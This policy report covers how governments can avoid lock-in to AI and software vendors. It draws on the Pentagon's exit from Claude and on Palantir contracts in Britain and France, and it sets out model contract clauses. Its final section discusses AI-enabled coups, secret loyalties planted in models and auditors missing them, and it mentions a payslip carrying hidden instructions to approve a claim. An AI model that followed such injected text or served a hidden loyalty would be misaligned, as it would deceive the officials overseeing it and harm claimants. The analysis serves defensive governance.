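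Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But several people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report on the BBC's story. They also described Claude as part of Maven, though the TVN24 report doesn't make clear whether it still was that week.

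Both accounts may be partly right. Palantir could have switched Maven's main language features early, while analysts elsewhere kept using Claude or some older Maven workflows still relied on it. Michael had an interest in making the exit sound easy, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. The software's logs should show which model answered each request, which would settle the question. The Pentagon missed the original August date by more than a month, but the final date by days at most.

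### Departures and renewals in Britain

Palantir has lost other British work, mostly where its software had a limited role. The housing ministry replaced the company's system for housing Ukrainian refugees with one it runs itself. In *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals*, Dark (2026) reports that the ministry says the change has saved millions of pounds. Dark is a critic of Palantir, but the savings claim comes from the ministry, which had no obvious reason to embarrass a supplier it had chosen.

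This is the best British example of an agency leaving a vendor whose service was free at first. The scheme had one purpose and one ministry in charge, and new arrivals had probably fallen since the first rush in 2022, so the ministry could rebuild a system whose requirements it understood. The health department seems to have done something similar in 2021. *The UK government has ended Palantir’s NHS data deal*, an openDemocracy account by a campaigner who had supported legal action over Palantir's contracts, reports that the department dropped the company from a social-care data system and planned to run its own. According to europeanpowell, the Cabinet Office also dropped a Palantir tool for tracking border flows in 2024, and five police forces in the East Midlands ended a trial.

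On 30 December 2025 the Ministry of Defence renewed its agreement with Palantir without competition, for £240.6 million, more than three times the value of the previous agreement. The operator of Britain's electricity grid also renewed its contract with the company without competition. europeanpowell reports that both relied on an exemption in procurement law for cases where competition is absent "for technical reasons".

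The ministry's larger contract doesn't prove that Palantir raised its prices, because it may buy more software. According to a Financial Times story that reached europeanpowell through another website, the grid operator said its critical processes now relied too heavily on Palantir for it to hold a competition. If the operator did say this, it is the plainest admission of lock-in by any British customer of Palantir. The exemption from competition makes sense when only one company in the world can do a job, but the operator's own earlier purchases seem to have left it with only one practical supplier.

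### What makes leaving cheap or expensive

How hard a product is to leave seems to depend more on how deeply an agency has built it into its work than on how good it is. The Pentagon's staff thought highly of Claude, but the fact that other software called on it mattered more. Greater Manchester's NHS has assembled its data system from separate parts, which Hennessy says lets it replace one without ruining the rest. He describes the FDP as a single all-in-one product. A customer that can replace its system one part at a time can learn from a small first step and stop if that goes badly.

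An agency also needs to own its workflows in a form that another supplier can use. Hennessy compares the FDP to a bank vault in which each NHS body has a safety deposit box. A customer that changes banks can take the contents but must leave behind some of the tools used to make them. Shadbolt advised MPs to get a warranty that the NHS's shared data definitions contain none of Palantir's intellectual property. He added that Palantir will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work, which would help it in the next tender if ministers let it bid.

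The Pentagon's substitutes improved while it was preparing to leave Claude. In March, a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He had pushed for the change, so his report needs independent confirmation. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, but blamed the difference on features the Pentagon's own platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents. An agency that compares only the models could therefore underestimate what its staff will lose.

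Staff can make a move cheaper only if the agency still employs them. Hennessy told the committee that during its reorganisation the NHS had lost data specialists it needed, because they took voluntary redundancy. Letting them go saved money at once but may cost more later, since an organisation without its own specialists must pay a supplier both to run the old system and to explain it to the next supplier. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining staff would take much longer than replacing the model.

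Large organisations also use up much of their notice period before anyone changes a system. The Pentagon's memo of 2 April allowed 180 days, but the Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May, 49 days later. The Air Force's research laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July and asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. Breaking Defense notes that many companies could not easily tell whether they used Claude, because it might be inside software they had bought from someone else. An agency that keeps a current list of where each model runs could avoid most of that delay.

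Other customers' plans also affect the cost of leaving. The Ministry of Defence's agreement with Palantir ends in March 2029, the same month as the NHS contract, so if both left then, they could push up each other's costs. If they start talking to each other in 2027, they could instead share some of the cost of preparing a rival supplier, and Palantir would have to negotiate with two large customers that might both leave.

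## Writing contracts that keep control with the state

A buyer can protect itself against lock-in most cheaply before it signs, while several companies are still competing for the contract. After signing, it has to buy any missing right from the only company that can grant it. It also needs to match each contract term to a control point. A right to export records, for example, won't help an office whose AI developer has retired the model it uses.

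### What the law already provides

An official should first find out which protections the law supplies, because nobody needs to bargain for those.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions on matters such as a person's housing or access to government services. According to National Law Review, agencies must offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and must stop or pause high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. These rules would probably cover the hypothetical benefits office if it were a federal agency. It could pause its model only if the contract allowed this without penalty and enough caseworkers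 remained to do the work.

OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), governs how agencies buy AI. It applies to tenders issued from 30 September 2025 and to renewals after that date. Some of its provisions bind agencies much more tightly than others.

| Subject | What the contract should contain | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, open pricing | Mandatory, though agencies choose the terms |
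| Agency data | A permanent ban on training commercial models with non-public data, unless the agency consents | Mandatory |
| Testing | Regular tests by the agency, using data the vendor can't see | Mandatory |
| New model versions | Performance standards before release, or a return to the old version | Encouraged |
| New AI features | Notice before the vendor adds them | For agencies to consider |

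An official who copied only the mandatory terms would therefore have good rights over data but few over model replacement. The memorandum also exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, so it would not have helped the Pentagon with Claude on classified networks. In a footnote, Vought suggests favouring vendors that avoid bulk pricing and exclusive discounts. The $1 deals that the General Services Administration signed four months later seem to conflict with that advice, although the agency made similar deals with several rival vendors.

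A July 2025 executive order on political neutrality in AI added a useful rule that the vendor pays to remove its language model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the terms. In May 2026, the OECD's entry on *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026) still described M-25-22 as guidance for agencies. An official signing a contract in December should check for later amendments, because OMB can change a memorandum without a vote in Congress.

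Britain's Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025. Public bodies must track and publish performance measures for contracts above £5 million, according to Stotles' *Palantir NHS contract* (2026), a guide for suppliers. The Act normally requires competition, but a public body may award a contract directly if only one supplier can do the work "due to an absence of competition for technical reasons" and no reasonable alternative exists. It may also do so when adding to an existing system, if a different supplier's product would be incompatible and cause disproportionate technical difficulties.

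An agency that uses one of these exemptions once can usually use it again at every renewal. Legislators could therefore require the agency to publish a plan for doing without the exemption next time.

Accounts differ on which exemption the Ministry of Defence used for its latest Palantir agreement. europeanpowell cites the exemption for technical reasons, while TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* refers to a defence and security exemption. The ministry's explanation that "only Palantir has sufficient expertise", quoted in Fakti.bg's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts*, fits the technical exemption better. The Fakti.bg article relays a Financial Times analysis, which found that more than 80% of the ministry's payments to Palantir over a decade were for contracts awarded without competition.

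Competition rules have more effect when someone outside the buying organisation applies them. In May 2026 London's mayor blocked a £50 million agreement between the Metropolitan Police and Palantir, whose previous agreement had cost less than £500,000. The mayor's policing office had found that the force broke procurement rules, according to Dark. Palantir responded with legal action, The New Arab reported.

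The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, regulates how customers, including public bodies, leave a cloud provider. A customer has to give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It may charge no more than its own costs for the switch until 12 January 2027, and it may not charge for switching after that date.

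These rights apply to the customer's data but not the provider's intellectual property, so a ministry can't use them to obtain model weights. They also don't cover the cost of rebuilding applications. Rob Thompson, the NHS's most senior digital official, told the Health and Social Care Committee that changing a large system takes between one and three years (*Federated Data Platform*, 2026). The Act exempts services built mainly to one customer's specification from several of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for tailored services under older contracts, so a body with such a contract should check whether that has become law. The Act protects customers in the EU, so England's NHS can't rely on it.

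### Owning the work and taking it away

The buyer should own everything that anyone creates for its service, including the coded rules, data definitions, prompts and test cases. Ownership reduces the supplier's control over rules and workflows, and it costs little if the buyer asks for it before the work starts. According to JD Supra, M-25-21 calls for US agencies to keep the ability to reuse and share AI code and models where the law allows.

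Ownership is more useful if the buyer holds a current copy of the code. In the benefits office, the consultancy could deliver each change to a code store that the ministry controls, with a note explaining why it made the change. A new supplier could then learn from the note on student loans, for instance, that the office spreads the loans across the term and which regulation this was meant to follow.

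Exporting records in open formats limits the data platform's control over them, but an open format doesn't guarantee a usable export. Suppose a benefits office exports one table of claimants and another of tenancies, both in a format that any database can read. If the export leaves out the reference numbers that connect the tables, nobody can tell which claimant has which tenancy. The contract should require the export to include these links, the history of changes and the decision logs, as well as the records.

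NHS England relies heavily on contract terms for leaving a vendor. Its *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* cites clear provisions for migrating data and services, and its contract explainer lists "robust exit planning" among the safeguards against lock-in. When MPs asked for evidence of a plan for leaving, the official in charge, Ayub Bhayat, pointed to the review of the existing contract. Thompson added that the NHS could work out the risks of a move only once it knew the winning bidder.

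The NHS can test much of the process of leaving a vendor before it has a replacement system, though it can't yet test the move to the new one. A hospital could export a month of records, load them into an ordinary database and list the applications that no longer worked. This would take some engineering time and give ministers a better estimate of the cost of switching.

### Freezing the model

A clause that fixes the model version, its instructions and its filters addresses the developer's power to change how claims are decided. The contract also needs a promise from the developer to give notice before retiring that version. The benefits office needs about ten weeks to test a new version, so six months' notice would leave time to reject the first replacement and test another, though twelve months would be safer.

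The host will charge for keeping an old model running, because it occupies chips that could serve newer ones. But going back to an old version is technically easy, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4o. The contract should make one exception, allowing the host to tighten a filter immediately in a security emergency if it tells the office the same day.

### Escrow and step-in rights

Under an escrow agreement, an independent company holds a copy of the supplier's code and releases it to the customer after a defined event, usually when the supplier becomes insolvent or abandons the software. The customer pays a yearly fee and should pay extra for the escrow company to test the copy by building working software from it, since an incomplete copy is useless.

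This would protect the benefits office fairly well against losing the consultancy's rules engine, but it works less well for a frontier AI model. The weights are the developer's most valuable asset, and a leak from the escrow company could destroy much of that value. No frontier developer is publicly known to have agreed to such a deposit for a government. A customer that received the weights would also need suitable chips and the software that runs the model.

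Escrow also does little to protect against a higher price, because raising the price is not a default. In the Dutch dispute, the tunnels agency already had VMware's software on its own computers but lacked maintenance, which a stored copy would not have supplied.

Step-in rights, which the NHS has over the FDP, give a customer control over operations only if the customer, or a company it chooses, can also take over the hosting contract, passwords and key staff. A customer can test its rights by asking another company to operate a copy of the service for a day. If no company is willing, the right has little practical value.

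### Keeping a second supplier at work

A second supplier protects the customer only if it already does some of the work. The benefits office could send 5% of its claims to another developer's model to keep that model's prompts up to date and its security approval valid. If the first developer raised its price or refused to allow a use, the office could then move the rest of its claims within days. The Pentagon, which had no second model on its classified networks, needed a little over seven months to replace Claude.

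Some layers cost much more to duplicate than others. A second model adds a small usage bill and some testing, while a second data platform would double the licences, the connectors and much of the staff training. The office should therefore duplicate the model and rely on ownership and rehearsed exports for the platform.

An app store is a weaker form of the same idea. NHS England's "Solution Exchange" encourages other suppliers to offer applications for the FDP. Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute told MPs that other suppliers currently had no opportunity to compete for, say, the cancer application. Even if many suppliers used the exchange, every application would still depend on Foundry.

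Two suppliers can also fail together. If each model has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is $0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$, or one in 2,500. If both run on a cloud that itself has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing both rises to slightly more than one in 100. The fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia in October 2025 disrupted many unrelated services at once, including some run by Britain's tax authority. The second model should therefore run on a different company's cloud, even if this costs more. If both developers and both clouds are American, one order from Washington could still cut off a foreign customer's access to both models.

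### Running an open model on the state's own computers

A state can do without an outside host by running the model itself. It could run a closed model if the developer agreed to install a copy, but the developer would still control new versions. With an open-weight model, the state also decides which version to run and for how long.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap could matter a great deal in cyber defence, but it hardly matters to an office that uses a model to read payslips, provided the model passes the office's acceptance tests.

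The benefits office would not need much computing power. If the model reads and writes 20,000 tokens (fragments of words) for each claim, a thousand claims a day come to 20 million tokens. A server that handles 2,000 tokens a second would finish them in under three hours. The office should still buy a second server and keep it in another building.

Staff would cost more than the servers. If each server costs £300,000 and lasts four years, the pair would cost £150,000 a year. Six engineers, about the fewest needed to keep someone on call at all times, would cost £480,000 a year at £80,000 each. They may also be hard to hire. Bhayat said his data engineers earn £49,000 to £90,000, while an MP on the committee put private-sector pay at £70,000 to £100,000. Several offices could share one team, which would suit a government better than each office building its own.

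The office would also take over security work that a vendor now does. It would have to update the software that runs the model and check that nobody had altered the weights. It would also need its own filters to catch hidden instructions, such as a line in a claimant's payslip telling the model to approve the claim. An open model, like any other, can contain hidden behaviour from its training. The office should read the licence before choosing an open model, since some come with a usage policy. A US agency would also have to consider M-25-22's preference for American AI.

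Self-hosting is therefore a good choice for a stable, high-volume task in a government that can staff a shared service. An office with two technicians that hosted its own model would depend on those two people instead of on a vendor. Such an office would do better to rent a frozen model and keep an open one ready as a substitute.

### Building the system in-house

The best-documented British case is the housing ministry's replacement of the Palantir system used to house Ukrainian refugees. In early 2023 the ministry considered moving to another platform but decided against it. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Homes for Ukraine* cites a new supplier's start-up costs, the risk of delay and possible quality problems. That September the ministry extended Palantir's contract for a year at £5.5 million.

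In the summer of 2024 the same ministry began building its own system, with less than a year to finish. MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026), the ministry's own account, says it wanted to save on support costs and "control the system data and code". The ministry's claim to save "millions of pounds a year in running costs", quoted on the technology blog shkspr.mobi, is plausible given what the extension cost.

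Both decisions may have been right, because in early 2023 the scheme was only about a year old and officials were still learning what it needed. An agency that once judged a move too risky should therefore reassess the risk before each renewal.

The other remedies also depend on an in-house team, because someone has to read the exported data and test the new model. Bhayat confirmed that cuts to NHS England and the regional boards would leave them with fewer people who can do this work.

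### Greater Manchester's own platform

Greater Manchester's integrated care board declined to join the FDP and uses its own platform for analysis. NHS Greater Manchester's *Our position on FDP* describes a platform that the board and its partners own and govern. The platform costs £2.53 million a year to run and serves about 3.3 million people.

Manchester's chief data officer, Matt Hennessy, told MPs that the region's technology "can match anything that the Palantir FDP can do". The strongest criticism of that claim is Bartlett's *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*. Bartlett led the engineering team that built the FDP's national products, so he knows the platform well, and his reputation is tied to it. He argues that Manchester's data warehouse lets analysts study what happened, whereas the FDP gives ward staff tools to arrange what happens next. Hospitals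 in the region do use an FDP tool for diagnostic queues.

Bartlett is right about the difference between the two products, but only partly fair in saying that Hennessy contradicted himself. Bartlett leaves out that Hennessy began his answer by "separating the trust's operational workflow" from the board's work. However, when the MP Martin Wrigley then suggested that Manchester had everything the FDP could do, and more, Hennessy did not correct him.

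The costs don't settle the argument either. Manchester's £2.53 million is about 77p per resident a year. The FDP's ceiling of £330 million over seven years is roughly 80p per person in England a year, and it includes hospital tools. Neither figure covers all the staff who run the system. Bartlett estimates that Manchester's platform cost £60–80 million over a decade with staff included, or about £1.80 to £2.40 per resident a year, though he could trace only £36 million in programme funding.

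Manchester is good evidence that a region can own its data platform and still let its hospitals buy national tools, but only weak evidence that anyone could quickly replace the FDP on hospital wards. By Bartlett's account, the platform still uses other companies' products, from Microsoft, Snowflake, Tableau and Graphnet, and the first three are American-owned. No single vendor controls the whole system, so the board has a better bargaining position than it would have with one supplier.

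### French intelligence and ChapsVision

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has used Palantir since 2016. The contract was meant to be temporary, but the DGSI renewed it three times between 2019 and 2025, according to Cryptoast's *Le français ChapsVision remplace Palantir pour nos services de renseignement* (2026). On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the French company ChapsVision would replace Palantir. The announcement came only six months after the latest renewal, as Stanciuc noted in *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* (2026). A government spokesperson said the selection process was still under way when the contract was renewed.

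Palantir's contract with France's DGSI runs until 2028, and the agency will keep using Palantir's tools until ChapsVision's are ready, to avoid a "capability gap", according to Mediafax's *Lovitura Europei pentru SUA*. The French government will pay for some overlap, but it chose a successor with possibly two years or more left on the old contract. The NHS will have about three months at best on its present timetable.

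It is too early to say whether replacing Palantir with ChapsVision works. *L'américain Palantir vs le français ChapsVision* (Ferjou and Dulin, 2026) describes six years of quiet competition before the announcement and a dependence that France has shifted rather than ended. That seems right, because Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026) reports that the company's platform is due to equip much of the French administration beyond the DGSI. ChapsVision could therefore gain a position across agencies like Palantir's in Washington.

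Laurence reports in *Pourquoi la DGSI choisit ChapsVision pour remplacer Palantir* that ChapsVision also has an independent ethics committee that can veto contracts and halt projects already under way. Some citizens will welcome this, but for a ministry that relies on the software, the committee is a control point much like Anthropic's usage policy. France does gain leverage of its own, because its courts and parliament have authority over a French company and Washington cannot simply order that company to stop. A contract with ChapsVision still needs the same terms on ownership, export and exit as one with an American vendor.

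### When bidders object

Strict terms can drive away good bidders. A developer with plenty of commercial customers may decline to keep old models running for one ministry, which may then have to choose a supplier that accepts the terms but whose model misreads more payslips. A firm with twenty staff also can't easily carry heavy liabilities or pay for yearly escrow tests, so a contract designed to prevent dependence on a large vendor could leave only large vendors able to bid.

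The buyer can ask bidders to price each demanding term separately. If twelve months' retirement notice costs £200,000 a year more than six, officials can compare that with the cost of a rushed migration. If every bidder refuses a term, officials learn before signing that they must manage the risk another way. Small agencies can rarely negotiate, so a central purchasing body should obtain the basic terms for all agencies.

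### Model clauses for the benefits office

The clauses below are a starting point for the office's lawyers. "The supplier" is the consultancy that acts as prime contractor.

1. The supplier obtains the rights in this contract from the AI developer, the data platform company and the cloud company, and gives the ministry their signed agreement before work starts.
2. The ministry owns all rules, prompts, data definitions, settings, test cases and documents that anyone creates for the service. The supplier delivers an up-to-date copy to the ministry's own code store every week.
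3. Every three months the supplier exports all records, the links between them and the decision logs in a published format. The ministry may withhold 5% of the quarter's fee until its staff have loaded the export into another product.
4. Nobody changes the model, its instructions or its filters without the ministry's written acceptance. The accepted version stays available for twelve months after the developer offers a successor. In a security emergency the host may tighten a filter at once, if it tells the ministry the same day.
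5. The ministry may use the model to read documents, check claims for fraud and draft letters. Later changes to a usage policy do not affect these uses. An independent adjudicator decides any dispute about them, and the service continues in the meantime.
6. No company suspends the service over a disagreement about money or terms. A company that receives a legal order to stop tells the ministry immediately, unless the law forbids this.
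7. The supplier keeps a second developer's model working on 5% of claims, on a different company's cloud. Twice a year it demonstrates that this model can handle all of them.
8. An independent company holds the code for the rules engine and the connectors, and builds working software from it once a year. If the supplier becomes insolvent or stops the service for two working days, the ministry receives the code and may run the service itself or appoint someone else.
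9. The supplier gives 90 days' notice of any change in its ownership, or as much as the law permits. For a year after the change, the ministry may leave without penalty at the existing prices.
10. Prices at renewal rise no faster than inflation. When the contract ends, the supplier continues the service for up to 24 months at the same prices and helps the new supplier at daily rates fixed in this contract.
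11. The ministry's own engineers carry out at least a third of all repairs and changes, with the supplier's help where they need it.

If bidders resist, the office could shorten the twelve months in clause 4 to six and drop the yearly build in clause 8. It should hold out for clauses 1, 2 and 7. Without clause 1, the AI developer and the cloud company would have no obligations to the ministry. Clause 2 preserves the knowledge that a new supplier would need most, and clause 7 lets the office keep paying rent during a legal dispute.

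## Judging whether a vendor could take over or withhold a state function

A good contract protects the benefits office only if the supplier obeys it or a court can enforce it in time. In the worst case, a supplier, or someone who works for it, ignores the contract and uses the supplier's role in government to gain political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. The report deals mainly with future systems that outperform human experts at tasks such as strategy, cyber operations and weapons design, and it considers the threat from heads of government as well as AI companies. Its argument therefore needs some adapting before it applies to the vendors that governments use now.

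### From leverage to political power

People who seize power usually need many others to cooperate. If enough soldiers won't march and enough officials won't process the orders, the attempt fails. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do this work instead, so that a handful of people would be enough. Applied to vendors, the argument has four premises:

1. Software replaces officials whose refusal used to limit abuse.
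2. A few firms supply the software for many state functions.
3. A firm, or someone inside it, can make the systems serve its own interests.
4. The state can't detect this, or can't replace the systems, in time.

Officials' refusals have mattered. In Donald Trump's first term, a career civil servant disclosed the administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, and impeachment proceedings followed (Goodwin and Salem, 2026, *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*). Software handling the same payments would have raised no alarm unless someone had designed it to. There is also evidence that software can replace people in some cases. In Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. But nobody has shown that any of the missing staff would have refused an unlawful order, so it is plausible but unproven that replacing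 them removes a restraint. In English hospitals, the FDP mostly advises staff, who can still refuse.

Moynihan reports in *Procurement, Capacity and Soverignity* that the US government spends about $750 billion a year on procurement, roughly twice what it spends on its own employees. Goodwin and Salem point out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all offer Claude within products that agencies use, so agencies with different suppliers may depend on the same model. They add that nobody can reliably identify which government software was written with Claude Code. That matters less for a vendor's power to withhold a function, because finished code keeps running if Anthropic leaves. Many agencies could also switch to a rival model. It is therefore much less certain that one firm could stop many state functions at once than that its technology is used in them.

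The third premise concerns secret loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines these as cases where someone has intentionally made a model advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling the people who use or check it. The nearest public example is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk owned, said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from information the model had about its own origins. If so, the behaviour wasn't a secret loyalty, though it looked like one from the outside.

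Researchers have deliberately built small models that favour someone under narrow conditions, so a narrow secret loyalty is plausible. A broad loyalty, where the model judges for itself in any situation what would help whoever it secretly serves, is speculative because it is not known whether anyone could build such a model. No vendor is publicly known to have supplied a government with either kind.

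The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Replacing a vendor can be slow, as when the Pentagon needed more than seven months to remove Claude. A government could also plausibly fail to detect a hidden loyalty, because auditors who could only send prompts have missed planted objectives in experiments. But a vendor that often uses a hidden loyalty will leave evidence, such as payments to the wrong accounts or a pattern of strange refusals. A loyalty that almost never affects a decision is harder to find but gives the vendor little power, unless it is used at a single decisive moment, such as a disputed election or the first hours of a war.

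Even if all four premises hold, the vendor controls some software but not the state. A company that took over the rent payments could cause weeks of misery, but judges, police officers and soldiers would have no reason to accept it as the government. The idea that a vendor could go from controlling a function to controlling a country is speculative at present, but it would become more plausible if the same few systems also directed the police and armed forces.

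### Four outcomes, from higher prices to direct control

A vendor can do serious harm without attempting anything like a coup, so an assessor should judge each kind of outcome separately.

| Outcome | What the vendor needs | Nearest known case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better commercial terms | A customer that can't leave cheaply | Broadcom's new terms for the Dutch tunnels agency | Documented |
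| Influence over policy | Officials who need its help, or political influence | Intuit and free tax filing in the US | Documented, but through lobbying |
| Refusal of service in a crisis | Power to stop the service, and no substitute ready | Microsoft's withdrawal of some services from an Israeli intelligence unit | Plausible for an essential public service |
| Direct control of a function | An executed function that it can alter and officials can't quickly stop | None publicly known | Speculative |

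Moynihan writes that Intuit, which sells tax software to the American public, used its political influence to stop the Internal Revenue Service from building a free filing service that the agency later proved it could build. Intuit did not need to threaten to cut off a service. An assessor who finds a vendor influencing policy should therefore ask whether the vendor would keep that influence if the agency had a second supplier. If it would, lobbying rules will do more good than a better contract.

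Moynihan gives a similar example of commercial pressure. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, recalled officials saying that a programme without a few million dollars for the software company Oracle would face endless protests and lawsuits. This is one former official's recollection on social media, but a vendor could make such a threat without controlling a running system.

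AI might also influence policy without the vendor making any demands. Staff in every branch of the US government use the same few models for background research, bill summaries and first drafts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that when someone asks a chatbot for policy options, it has to list one of them first. A slight preference repeated in thousands of offices could affect decisions. This is plausible, but nobody is known to have measured such an effect on legislation.

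Refusing service in a crisis takes less preparation than controlling a function directly, because the vendor only has to stop the service, but everyone will know who did it. To control a function secretly, the vendor must change individual decisions while officials continue to trust the results. An agency can make secret control much harder by keeping enough staff to check a sample of live decisions and giving them the power to stop the system.

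### What the state can do in return

Only some of the state's counter-leverage can restore the service as well as punish the vendor. The times in the next table are rough inferences, based partly on actual Dutch and Pentagon experience.

| Tool | Effect on the vendor | How soon the service could return |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | It loses this customer's payments | Only when a substitute is ready |
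| Exclusion from procurement | It loses government business and perhaps private customers | Only when a substitute is ready |
| Court order to perform the contract | It pays penalties until it complies | Days to weeks |
| Defense Production Act order | It must supply or risk prosecution | Days, if it complies and no court intervenes |
| Criminal prosecution | Individuals may go to prison | Usually too late to help |
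| Regulation | It faces new duties, fines or loss of a licence | Months to years |

Punishing a vendor does not always make it concede. Anthropic kept its two bans even though it expected the designations to cost it billions of dollars. A threat to exclude a vendor is also less credible if the state needs its product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August 2026 that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive settings.

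Criminal law works best against individuals. An employee who secretly made a benefits model divert payments would probably commit fraud or computer sabotage, and the prospect of prison may deter people whom a fine on their employer would not. But prosecutors need to discover the act first, and a company that openly declines to renew a contract normally commits no crime.

Regulators can put pressure on a vendor in more ways than a single customer can. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, lists antitrust enforcement, security authorisations and export licences for chips, all of which the executive branch controls. A vendor that won a dispute with one agency could lose far more elsewhere. But these powers exist for other purposes, and a government that uses them to win a contract dispute risks a legal challenge like Anthropic's.

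### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is the strongest American tool for forcing a company to supply the state. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the Act's main compulsion clause contains two kinds of power.

The US government can require a company to perform defence orders before all others. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. If an AI developer ran short of chips, it would have to serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers, but the product and its terms would stay the same.

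The government can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks are necessary for national defence. It rationed metals this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. But the former military appeals judge James Baker, whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had hardly used the allocation power since Korea, so courts have said little about its limits.

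The Pentagon could have used these wider powers to demand the existing Claude from Anthropic without the contractual bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, while Anthropic would argue that it sells no such product to anyone. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can require the company to accept the order. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause slightly favours the government, though neither side would be certain to win.

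A demand to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government order a new product. If courts regard a developer's training choices as expression, forced retraining might also violate its freedom of speech. Experts quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* called this use of the law unprecedented. The administration then apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain designation, as Lawfare reported, so no court has decided whether the Act allows such an order or whether it would violate free speech.

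Forced retraining would also be hard to verify. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. A model that Anthropic retrained under threat of prosecution would deserve even less trust, and the Pentagon would have to check it with the same imperfect tests. The Act is therefore better suited to keeping an existing model in service than to changing how a model behaves.

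The government might be able to change a company's behaviour without winning in court. Because disobedience carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can happen within days. The threat alone may be enough, just as the press owner in Klein and colleagues' example could profit from a threat that was illegal to carry out.

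An official who wants to rely on the Act should check its current text. When Hegseth made his threat, the Act's latest extension ran only to September 2026. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the president later invoked it to spend $150 million on fuel production. That suggests Congress kept at least part of the Act in force, but the power to finance refineries is separate from the power to compel a contract. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning the law into a general tool of economic intervention. A power broad enough to stop a vendor from withholding an essential service could also let a president overrule a vendor's objection to abuse.

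### When these powers fail

A foreign government has the fewest options. Britain can cancel Palantir's contracts, but it can't use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply a hospital. The vendor's home government may even be the source of the problem. Moynihan cites Portugal's defence minister, who feared that Washington might restrict the use, maintenance or spare parts of American aircraft. Canada's government has concluded that complete digital autonomy is impossible, so it aims to keep its services running and its decisions independent, wherever the technology comes from. For a benefits office, that would mean having a tested substitute outside the vendor's country.

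Ending a vendor's contract also harms the state if there is no substitute, and even a fast remedy may arrive too late in a short crisis. Suppose an office can handle urgent cases by hand for $h$ days, and its fastest legal or technical remedy restores the service after $r$ days. The vendor can cause serious harm whenever $r > h$. An office that can cope for four days gains little from a court order on day ten, even if the penalty is large. The office could raise $h$ by keeping more caseworkers or lower $r$ by keeping a second model running, but it has to do so before the dispute begins.

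These remedies can also fail if the officials who control them don't want to use them. Moynihan, a strong critic of the Trump administration, points to Elon Musk, who was the largest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign and later held a government position. Federal agencies depend on Musk's companies for space flights and satellite internet, and the Pentagon uses Grok. A president deciding whether to enforce a contract against Musk would be dealing with a political ally, although this doesn't prove that Musk has coerced the state.

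A change of government could restore the state's willingness to act. The Government Contractor (2026), a procurement law journal, warned companies involved in Trump's most contested programmes that a Democratic White House in 2029 could use procurement against them. But such leverage is also dangerous, because a vendor that expects to lose its contracts when the other party wins has a stronger reason to help its allies stay in power.

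### If no vendor can refuse

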